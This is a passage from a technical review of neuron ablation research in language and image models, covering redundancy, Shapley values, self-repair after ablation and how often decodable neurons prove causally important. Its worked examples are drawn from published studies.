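The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result among the participants. Applied to neurons, it starts from a model with all the neurons ablated and restores them one at a time in some order. A neuron's value is the average improvement when it returns, taken over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)

Here V is the model's performance, and S is the set of neurons restored before neuron i.

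In the example where either neuron is enough, restoring A first raises the output from 0 to 1, but restoring it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is 0.5. If both neurons are needed, A adds nothing when restored first and 1 when restored second, which also averages 0.5. In the additive case, it adds 0.5 in either order. Shapley values correct the false impression that A is useless, but they are the same in all three cases. They also shrink as the number of duplicates grows, so each of 50 interchangeable neurons would get only 0.02.

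In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated these values for filters in image classifiers. A filter is a unit that applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each added filter doubles the computation needed for the exact values, so they sampled random orders instead. They also skipped the part of each order where too many filters were missing for the network to work, and took further samples only for filters that might still belong among the top 100. The last two shortcuts each reduced the computation about tenfold. In a network with 2,976 filters, the selective sampling still used up to 10,000 samples for most filters, or as many as 30 million in total.

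In the tests "Neuron Shapley" reports on Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, ablating the ten with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and ablating the top 20 cut it to 8 percent. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference. The paper also ranked filters by their contribution to recognising each of four kinds of object, including zebras. Ablating the top filters in these rankings damaged recognition more than ablating those with the largest effects in single ablations. Redundancy would produce this result, because single ablation undervalues filters that have substitutes.

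Ghorbani and Zou also trained a network with dropout, which randomly silences units during training. This network was more robust to the removal of its most valuable filters, presumably because dropout encourages redundancy, but removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

One objection to Shapley values is that they depend heavily on networks with many units missing, which behave unlike the intact model. For language models, computing them within a small group of neurons seems more practical. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so a researcher can test every subset.

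### Early estimates from BERT and XLNet

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) made one of the first large measurements of redundancy in transformers. They studied BERT and XLNet, another early language model, and counted each dimension of the hidden state as a neuron, which gave 768 neurons in each of 13 layers. They recorded the neurons' values on about 44,000 tokens and calculated the correlation r between every pair. Using 1 − |r| as the distance between two neurons, they grouped nearby neurons into clusters and kept one at random from each.

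Classifiers trained after removing 85 percent of the 9,984 dimensions in BERT, or 92 percent in XLNet, were as accurate, averaged over eleven language tasks, as classifiers trained on all the dimensions.

These figures are easy to overinterpret because they come from a distance limit of 0.7, which allows groups to merge when their average absolute correlation is only about 0.3. Many of the removed dimensions may therefore have been far from copies of those that remained. With a stricter limit of 0.3, about 95 percent of clusters contained only dimensions from the same layer or adjacent ones. Some of the similarity between layers arises because each transformer layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so a dimension keeps much the same value from one layer to the next.

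Dalvi and colleagues removed dimensions from the classifiers' input, not from the running model. Their result shows that information is available in many places, but not that BERT could work without 85 percent of its dimensions. Multilingual BERT tolerates zeroing about 400 of the 768 dimensions in one layer, which is more direct evidence that a model can work without many of its dimensions, at least on an easy prediction task.

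### Six neurons for "an"

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared single and group ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient on ten million prompts and looked for groups that repeatedly ranked highly on the same prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer. After "an", these neurons make the model predict words that begin with a vowel.

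Zeroing all six neurons at the last token of 8,000 prompts ending in "an" changed the predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had already proved important. They removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers, except four that matter on most text, and tested all 64 subsets of the group.

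| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has by far the strongest effect on its own, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who removed the six neurons one at a time, leaving the other five in place, would have dismissed them all. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally but are partly interchangeable.

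The same figures could also come from neurons whose contributions add up. Suppose the ablations only shift probability between words that begin with a vowel and all other words. The KL values then imply that the log-odds of a vowel are about −4.5 with no neurons and 0.15 with the layer 14 neuron alone, a gain of about 4.7. The neurons in layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 together also add about 4.7. Added together, the two contributions would bring the log-odds to about 4.9, a probability of over 99 percent. That would leave the sixth neuron almost nothing to improve, which matches the table.

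This calculation is rough because it treats an average over 100 prompts as if it came from a single prompt. But it shows that redundancy can arise in the final conversion to probabilities, even if no neuron duplicates another. Measuring the change in log-odds for each single ablation would reveal contributions that the KL divergence does not show.

Not every group is redundant. In a group that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So even if we find that a group is necessary, we can infer little about any particular neuron in it.

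### Other tests of every subset

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case in two small Llama 3.2 models. It identifies four critical neurons in each model. Masking all four raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by up to five or six orders of magnitude, while masking any one, two or three did only mild damage. In terms of the invented example, the neurons are substitutes, because any one of them is enough to prevent the collapse, although the paper describes the effect as cooperative. Masking all four disrupts the model's language in general, so the result isn't evidence of redundancy for a particular concept.

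*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, using questions that require two steps. For example, the right answer to "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, the experiment replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, replacing all twelve made the model rank the intermediate answer above the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing twelve random neurons never did.

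The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer initially led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. (The researchers chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.) These pairs do not necessarily show strong redundancy, because many different subsets can overturn a small lead even if each neuron contributes separately.

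The effects on the logits support this explanation. Adding up the separate effects of the neurons in a subset predicted their joint effect well, although the actual effect was typically about 20 percent smaller. The neurons therefore overlapped somewhat but were far from full duplicates. These results can't show how common full duplicates are, because half of the twelve neurons were chosen for their large single effects and the rest by a gradient estimate, and both criteria tend to miss neurons with substitutes.

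Group ablation can also make neurons seem to carry information that they don't. In another experiment in the same paper, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the twelve activations with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so the model depended on their output even though it carried no information about the particular country. A researcher who ablates a larger group to get around redundancy should therefore repeat the test with values from other inputs.

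### Wording a null result

A researcher who ablates neurons only one at a time can't conclude that "the model does not use neuron A to recognise French". A more accurate report would be "With all other neurons intact, setting A to zero at every token changed the loss on French by 0.001 nats (95 percent interval −0.002 to 0.004)." This gives the replacement value, the measure and the largest effect consistent with the data, and makes clear that neurons that could substitute for A were left intact.

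If the researcher also ablates A together with the 20 neurons most correlated with it and still finds no effect, the claim can extend to that group, though not to neurons outside it. If the joint ablation does have an effect, A may be one of several substitutes, or the effect may come entirely from the other 20. Ablating only those 20 can help distinguish the two cases. If most of the behaviour returns, A can supply the signal without them.

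## Compensation: how later layers respond to an ablation

The measured effect of an ablation can be small because later layers compensate for it. Every layer after the ablation receives a different residual stream, so its attention heads and neurons may compute different outputs. If these push the prediction back towards its original value, they offset part of the damage. Many papers call this self-repair, although the model may have no mechanism dedicated to repair. Neurons that carry the same information can also hide each other's importance, even if none of them reacts to the ablation.

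### A worked example

Suppose a French neuron adds 3 directly to the logit of the correct next word. The table shows invented contributions to that logit before and after ablation.

| Source | Intact | Neuron ablated |
|---|---|---|
| French neuron | 3 | 0 |
| A later attention head | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A later neuron that lowers the logit | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

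The direct loss is 3 logits. But the later head now adds 1 logit more, and the later neuron subtracts 1 logit less, so the model regains 2. The researcher measures a loss of only 1 logit, a third of what the neuron contributed directly. In general,

compensation = total effect − direct effect

which here is −1 − (−3) = 2.

The formula gives a net figure. Later layers may also use the neuron's output, as they did with the German neuron in Pythia, and their contributions get worse when a researcher ablates it. If this removed another 2 logits in the example, the total loss would be 3, the same as the direct loss, and the formula would give zero compensation even though the head and the later neuron had regained 2 logits.

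### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, with the final normalisation fixed, and compared it with the total effect of ablating the layer.

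For most prompts and layers, the total loss was smaller than the direct loss. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also break later computations. To explain the smaller total loss, they remeasured every layer's direct effect after each ablation.

*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* found that some of the compensation came from attention. For example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

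The rest came from late MLP layers. In the intact model, several of these layers lowered the top answer's logit, partly cancelling what attention layers had added. After the ablation, they still lowered it, but by less. In the worked example, the later head behaves like attention layer 20 and the later neuron like these MLP layers.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, a direct loss of 3 logits would leave a measured loss of 0.9. The direct effect predicted compensation best for attention layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variation. Almost all the compensation for that layer came from MLP layers, whereas attention contributed more when earlier layers were ablated. The first few layers, by contrast, had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, presumably because so many later computations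 build on them.

Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training itself may sometimes break a component, which would favour models that can work without it, but they didn't test this.

They also describe two extreme cases that make ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose a component adds x to a logit. In pure erasure, a later component subtracts x whenever the first one adds it, so the net contribution is 0 with or without the first component. In pure takeover, a later component adds x only when the first one is missing, so the net contribution is always x. Ablating the first component leaves the logit unchanged in both cases, even though that component normally supplies the x in a takeover and has no net effect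 in an erasure.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a much larger disturbance than ablating a neuron, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They used a million tokens for most models, including Pythia and GPT-2 models, and fewer for larger ones such as Llama-7B. Because each head matters at only a few tokens, they focused on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

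Many heads in later layers had smaller total effects than direct effects in all the model families tested. On average, the layers after an ablated head only partly compensated for its loss.

These averages hid large differences between tokens. For the same head, later layers restored almost nothing on some tokens. On others they restored more than the head had contributed, so ablating it improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect at a token did not clearly predict the effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. A researcher therefore can't correct for it by multiplying every measured loss by a fixed number, such as three.

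### The share due to normalisation

Some compensation occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where neither attention nor MLP layers come afterwards. Only the final normalisation remains. An ablation changes the standard deviation by which it divides the stream from s to s′. For a component whose output goes straight to the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × direct effect

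An important head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. This makes s′ smaller than s, so the normalisation enlarges everything that is left. For example, if s/s′ is 1.02, the original logit is 10 and the direct effect of the ablation is −0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The change is smaller than the direct effect even though no other component has changed its output.

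This matters less if the outcome is a logit difference. The rescaling would also raise a wrong word's logit, for example from 8 to 8.16, so the right word's lead over it would grow by only 0.04.

The replacement value affects how often the stream shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, which the researchers chose as a clear example, s fell at 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. They advise against zero ablation partly for this reason.

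The paper's best-known figure is that normalisation accounts for about 30 percent of self-repair, but the calculation divides the amount that normalisation restores by the head's direct effect. In the worked example, 30 percent of the direct effect would be 0.9 logits, while 30 percent of the self-repair would be 0.6. The paper also caps the percentage at 0 and 100 for each token, because the raw values were too extreme to average. As it points out, an average of 30 percent could then mean that normalisation restored more than the whole direct effect at about 30 percent of tokens and nothing at the others. The figure is therefore good evidence that normalisation contributes to self-repair, but not good evidence of how much it contributes.

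### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also examined which neurons in the final MLP layer respond when an earlier head is ablated. They often found neurons that lower the right word's logit in the intact model and lower it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right word's logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3.

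A few neurons accounted for much of this response. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that restored the most made up for at least 10 percent of the ablated head's direct effect at over 40 percent of the selected tokens. But this measure exaggerates the role of a few neurons because it picks the largest of thousands of changes. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons in the layer also changed by small amounts, and many of these changes cancelled out.

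The neurons that compensated also varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons at more than 16 percent of the tokens where compensation was strongest. A researcher who identifies the compensating neurons on one set of prompts may therefore need to search again on another set.

### A law for true-or-false questions

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation looks noisy only because ordinary ablations disturb a component by a different amount on each input. They tested this by controlling that amount, the dose, on a scale from +1 (a neuron's normal value) to −1 (its value on a contrasting input).

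They asked instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They used 478 to 598 pairs per model, all of which the model judged correctly, and measured the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one.

They first looked for the neurons that carry the verdict, which they call the core. They had noticed these neurons because the neurons' activations separated true statements from false ones most sharply, so a sparse probe would probably have found them too. Llama's core is one neuron, and the other models have two each. The table shows the lead with the core at its normal values (+1) and at its values on the partner statement (−1). It also shows the contribution of the later neuron that opposed the core most strongly.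 All figures except percentages are sums over a true and a false statement.

| Model | Lead at +1 | Lead at −1 | Fall (%) | Opposing neuron at +1 | Opposing neuron at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9 | −2.14 | +1.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9 | −5.74 | −1.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6 | −1.52 | +0.07 |

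One or two neurons have a remarkably large effect, but the percentages are easy to misread. Ahmad and colleagues describe them as the core's share of the whole effect, although swapping every activation in the model would reverse the verdict, a fall of about 200 percent on the same scale. A dose of −1 removes the core's signal for the right verdict and adds an equal signal for the wrong one. If the lead changes roughly linearly, removing the core's signal without adding the opposite one would lower the lead by only 26 to 28 percent.

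Next, they measured how later units respond. They chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "fake". Some were MLP neurons, and others were directions in the output of attention heads or MLP layers, so the paper calls them all directions. They held the core at each dose in turn and replaced the later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement. The resulting fall in the lead is the direction's contribution. If the lead rises instead, the contribution is negative, meaning the direction was opposing the right verdict.

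They found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose

The constant can differ between true and false statements, but the slope is the same for both. For the opposing neuron in Qwen, the constant is about −1.79 and the slope −1.16. The formula gives −2.95 at a dose of +1 and −0.63 at −1, while the measured values for true statements were −2.86 and −0.50.

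A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal. As the core's signal for the right verdict weakens, the counterweight opposes it less. If the core signals the wrong verdict, the counterweight may support the right one. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 followed the law (52 counterweights and 16 relays). A direction counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero. It did not have to pass a test of straightness.

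A better test was to fit each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and use it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 91 percent of the variance in Llama, 90 in Qwen, 80 in Gemma and 65 in Mistral. The predicted doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should do fairly well. A slightly curved line through the same three points predicted the contributions better. The law is a good approximation, but the experiment doesn't show that the response is exactly linear. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the law fails.

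The slopes seem to reflect the model's weights. A direction's slope tended to be larger when its input weights more closely matched the core's output vector, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match also predicted the direction's contribution in the intact model about as well, so the correlation with slope isn't independent proof of the law. Ahmad and colleagues also found the main counterweights in the versions of these models without instruction tuning, which suggests they develop during pretraining.

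Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in contribution for the three counterweights tested. This is consistent with the 30 percent figure because the two experiments disturb the residual stream differently. Removing a component tends to reduce the stream's norm, whereas swapping in its opposite value doesn't necessarily do so.

### Recruited backups or released opposition

Researchers disagree about what compensating units do before an ablation. One view is that they are backups that contribute little until the main component fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that these units oppose the main component all along, and that ablating it only removes that opposition.

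This table uses made-up numbers to show how much a later unit contributes to the right answer when the main component is set to different activation levels. It illustrates the difference between backups that switch on suddenly and those that respond gradually.

| Behaviour of the later unit | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on once the signal has gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
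| Contributes more as the signal weakens | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Opposes the main component throughout | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The contribution rises by 2 between +1 and −1 in every row, so comparing only those two doses can't distinguish the rows. Intermediate doses reveal a unit that switches on suddenly. But a gradual backup and a standing opponent have the same slope and differ only in their contribution when the model is intact. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found are good evidence against sudden switches but don't by themselves rule out gradual backups.

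The strongest counterweights were already working against the right verdict in the intact model, since the opposing neuron in each of the four models had a negative contribution at +1. Some weaker directions look more like gradual backups. For example, one attention direction in Llama had a constant of +0.002 and a slope of −0.002, so it contributed about nothing in the intact model. However, these effects are so small that they hardly affect the verdict.

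The evidence from GPT-2 small is harder to interpret. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their test on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, for which earlier researchers had identified the main heads and several "backup" heads. They used two of the main heads as the core and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of the seven were supposed backups. The strongest had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. This head was already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict, so standing opposition describes it well. The other slopes don't show whether the backup heads oppose the main heads in the intact model or contribute more only when those heads fail.

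*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides some evidence that the backups normally contribute little. It ranks GPT-2 small's heads first by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model, then by how much that effect grows after three main heads are removed. The first ranking picked out the eight known backup heads only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.94 for the second. We would expect this result from gradual or sudden backups, although weak standing opponents might also be hard to spot in the first ranking.

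Rushing and Nanda suggest that gradual backups might exist because of "iterative inference", the hypothesis that each layer updates a draft of the final prediction in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. When an early head reduces some of the error, later heads have less to correct. If a researcher ablates the early head, that error remains, and a later head with the same ability can reduce it. As evidence for the hypothesis, they found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and that they also began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the main heads normally read. As evidence against it, they note that some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes.

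Both views may therefore be right about different components. Released opposition better explains the strongest counterweights and the neurons that stop erasing, while gradual recruitment is still plausible for the backup heads.

How to interpret a small ablation effect depends on whether later layers were already offsetting the neuron or began compensating only after the ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to a logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 1. If later layers normally cancel 2 of the 3, the neuron's net contribution in the intact model is 1, and the ablation has measured it correctly. If later layers add 2 only after the ablation, the neuron normally contributes all 3, and the ablation has underestimated it.

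### Limits of the new evidence

Nearly all the evidence for the law comes from one task, with the outcome measured at a single token. The GPT-2 experiment adds useful evidence, but its task is also narrow. Neither shows what happens when a model writes a long answer or when a French neuron is ablated on ordinary text, which also lacks the matched pairs that the dose scale needs.

Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose outputs are easy to read as words about truth. Other directions may respond differently, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not be typical of these models. The choice also makes it hard to tell how much of the total compensation the law explains. In Llama, the strongest counterweight's contribution rose by only 0.14 logits when the swap lowered the lead by 4.11 logits.

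Their result doesn't refute the claim that self-repair is noisy, either, because they tested their predictions against averages over hundreds of pairs, while Rushing and Nanda found the noise at individual tokens. Uneven doses may well cause some of that noise, but showing this would require predicting the compensation on single prompts. The work is also a recent preprint that other researchers have had little time to check.

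### Testing for compensation

The most direct test for compensation is to freeze later units at their outputs from the intact run, so they can't respond to the ablation. In the worked example, the logit then falls from 10 to 7. It falls only to 8 if attention can respond, and to 9 if both attention and MLP layers can. Freezing the final normalisation separately shows how much of the remaining change comes from rescaling.

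Freezing also blocks the useful effects that a neuron has through later layers. An early neuron may seem unimportant in a frozen model because almost all of its effect is indirect. Freezing the normalisation would likewise hide most of an entropy neuron's effect. The frozen outputs may also be inconsistent with the altered stream, which puts the model in another off-distribution state. Freezing can't distinguish a recruited backup from a released opponent, since either could account for the same 2 logits.

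The units can also influence each other, so the result may depend on which ones a researcher freezes. One head in the GPT-2 experiment had a curved response to the core. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the strongest counterweight together with the core, that head's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, because the counterweight had been absorbing much of the signal.

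Comparing the direct effect with the total effect takes less work, because the direct effect can be calculated from the neuron's output vector and the logit weights. A total effect well below the direct effect suggests compensation. But equal effects don't rule it out, because ablation may also harm later layers that use the neuron, and compensation may cancel that harm. Comparing token by token is best, because an average could combine tokens where later layers overcompensate with tokens where they don't compensate at all.

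Setting a neuron to several activation values shows whether the response is gradual. A French neuron with an activation of 2.5 on French and 0 on English could be set to 2.5, 1.875, 1.25, 0.625 and 0 on French text. If the logit falls linearly, a backup that switches on suddenly is unlikely. A bend may indicate such a backup, but it may also come from saturation elsewhere in the model. The curve doesn't identify which units respond, and a straight line doesn't distinguish gradual backups from standing opponents.

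To tell a backup from an opponent, the researcher has to find a unit that responds to the ablation and ablate it while the French neuron is still intact. In the worked example, ablating the later neuron would raise the right word's logit by 1.5 if nothing else changed, which identifies it as an opponent. Ablating a pure backup would have no effect unless the French neuron was also missing. This test works best when a few units do most of the compensating. If thousands of neurons each restore a tiny amount, ablating any one of them will have no measurable effect, and ablating them together may trigger further compensation in later layers.

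## How often decodable neurons prove causally important

Redundancy and compensation can hide a neuron's importance, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't settle whether the model uses that neuron. Estimating what share of all decodable neurons matter is harder still. None of the studies described here gives a reliable figure, although several provide some of the information needed to estimate it.

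### What a rate would require

To calculate how often decodable neurons prove causally important, the researcher has to define the pool of decodable neurons before intervening on any of them, because the size of that pool is the denominator. The pool could contain every neuron in a model that by itself detects at least one of 50 concepts, chosen in advance, with an F1 of at least 0.8 on new text. The researcher also has to decide beforehand what counts as an important effect. A neuron could count as important if intervening on it harms the model's performance on the concept more than intervening on 95 percent of control neurons does. The controls come from the same layer, and intervening on them disturbs the residual stream about as much. The researcher then has to publish results for the whole pool, including the neurons with no effect.

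Even then, the share of neurons that pass the test isn't the share that matter. About 5 percent of unimportant neurons pass by luck, and some important ones fail. If t is the true rate and w is the share of important neurons that the test detects, then

share that pass = w × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

Suppose 50 of 200 decodable neurons pass, or 25 percent. The true rate then depends heavily on w:

| Important neurons that the test detects (%) | Implied rate of important neurons (%) |
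|---|---|
| 100 | 21 |
| 80 | 27 |
| 50 | 44 |
| 30 | 80 |

Redundancy and compensation both lower w when a researcher ablates neurons one at a time, and none of these studies measures by how much. Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 200 neurons, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 25 percent figure is about 19 to 31 percent.

Quirke and colleagues came closest to counting how many decodable neurons in a language model are causally important. They had a defined set of 229 German neurons but reported only that ablating most of them had no noticeable effect.

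### Why the published cases mislead

Counting successes and failures in published papers would probably overstate how often decodable neurons matter, because a neuron with a clear effect makes a better paper than one without. Suppose 100 researchers each test one decodable neuron and 10 of the neurons matter. If the researchers publish all 10 successes but only 18 of the 90 failures, the success rate in the literature will be about 36 percent instead of 10 percent.

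The same selection happens within papers. A researcher may look through dozens of neurons and describe the one that responds most cleanly to a concept. Researchers also tend to choose concepts they expect the model to need, such as the language of a text. Gurnee and colleagues published their failures with neurons for gender and occupation, but the French neuron is better known.

Single-neuron ablations can underestimate a neuron's causal importance, because other parts of the model may carry the same information or compensate for its loss. An outcome measure that misses changes in the model's confidence can also hide the neuron's effect.

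There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel, because one affects which neurons papers report and the other affects the size of each measured effect. Researchers could easily publish a few striking successes while wrongly dismissing many neurons that matter in groups.

### The dispute over class-selective units

Researchers argued about a similar question in image classifiers, where they asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined a unit's class selectivity as

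selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on beds and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit was one neuron in a small network for handwritten digits, and one feature map (the outputs of one filter across the whole image) in two larger networks for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

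They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the network's loss on test images. They chose zero because replacing feature maps with their averages did more damage, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

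Selectivity differs from decodability, because a unit that carries some information about every class gets a low selectivity score. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts such information, and found much the same result. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

They measured the loss over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out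 of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

Ablating more selective units also did more damage to their worst-affected class. Both teams can therefore be right, because selectivity was a useful guide to a unit's effect on particular classes but a poor guide to its effect on the whole task.

For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. This is the closest result here to a rate of causal importance, but it isn't a rate for decodable units. It covers every unit in the layer, and it counts a unit if accuracy fell that much on any of the 365 classes, regardless of which class the unit responded to.

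Having so many chances to find a large loss matters because each class had only 200 test images. Suppose an ablation changes whether the network is right on 10 percent of a class's images, with gains and losses equally likely. The change in the class's accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points (the square root of 0.10/200), and the worst of 365 such classes would typically lose 6 or 7 points by chance alone. A 10-point threshold is therefore less strict than it sounds, though luck is unlikely to explain the largest losses, such as the 50 points the waterfall class lost when one unit was ablated.

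Zhou and colleagues had a good control for general damage. They randomly rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated the result back. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so deleting rotated coordinates removes as much of the squared length, on average, as deleting the original units. Deleting the original units still caused larger losses in individual classes.

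They also trained a classifier on units from three networks to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class ablating the unit would harm most. On units from two other networks, the classifier was right 38 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for random guessing. The relationship is strong, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

When Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout in the last convolutional layer, ablating a single unit there did far less damage to any class. The share of decodable neurons that prove causally important in one network may therefore not apply to another with the same architecture but different training.

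Neither team's ablations could show whether a network needs selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing how networks train. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

Penalising selectivity (negative α) raised one network's test accuracy by over 2 percent. In another network, Leavitt and Morcos could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity (positive α) made every network worse. They also checked whether the networks had merely moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had fallen there too.

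These results are strong evidence that networks can learn to do without selective units, but they don't show that a network trained in the usual way makes no use of them. Pythia, by comparison, came to depend on its German neuron only gradually. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the training data.

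Results for language were also inconsistent at the time. According to Leavitt and Morcos, in 2019 Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than ablating less selective ones, while Donnelly and Roegiest got equivocal results from ablating a well-known neuron for the sentiment of product reviews.

### Features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues compared decodability and causal importance more directly in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, though they used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They instructed the model to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true, and ranked 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used the alignment between a feature's output direction and the weights of a truth probe. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "true" over "false" with respect to the feature's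 activation. The top 100 features in each ranking included 12 that appeared in both, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

Deleting features that ranked high in both changed up to 27 percent of answers, but that figure came from a set of 54 features. The next table gives averages for sets of 16 and, for comparison, the effect of removing the whole probe direction.

| What they removed | Answers changed (%) |
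|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| Features from a learned mask | 17.6 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Top features by alignment with the probe | 6.1 |
| Top features by gradient | 5.4 |
| Random features | 0.8 |

The 12 percent overlap is a poor estimate of the share of decodable features that matter. A high gradient alone is weak evidence that a feature matters, since the top features by gradient changed no more answers than the top features by alignment. The overlap also depends on where the researcher cuts off each list.

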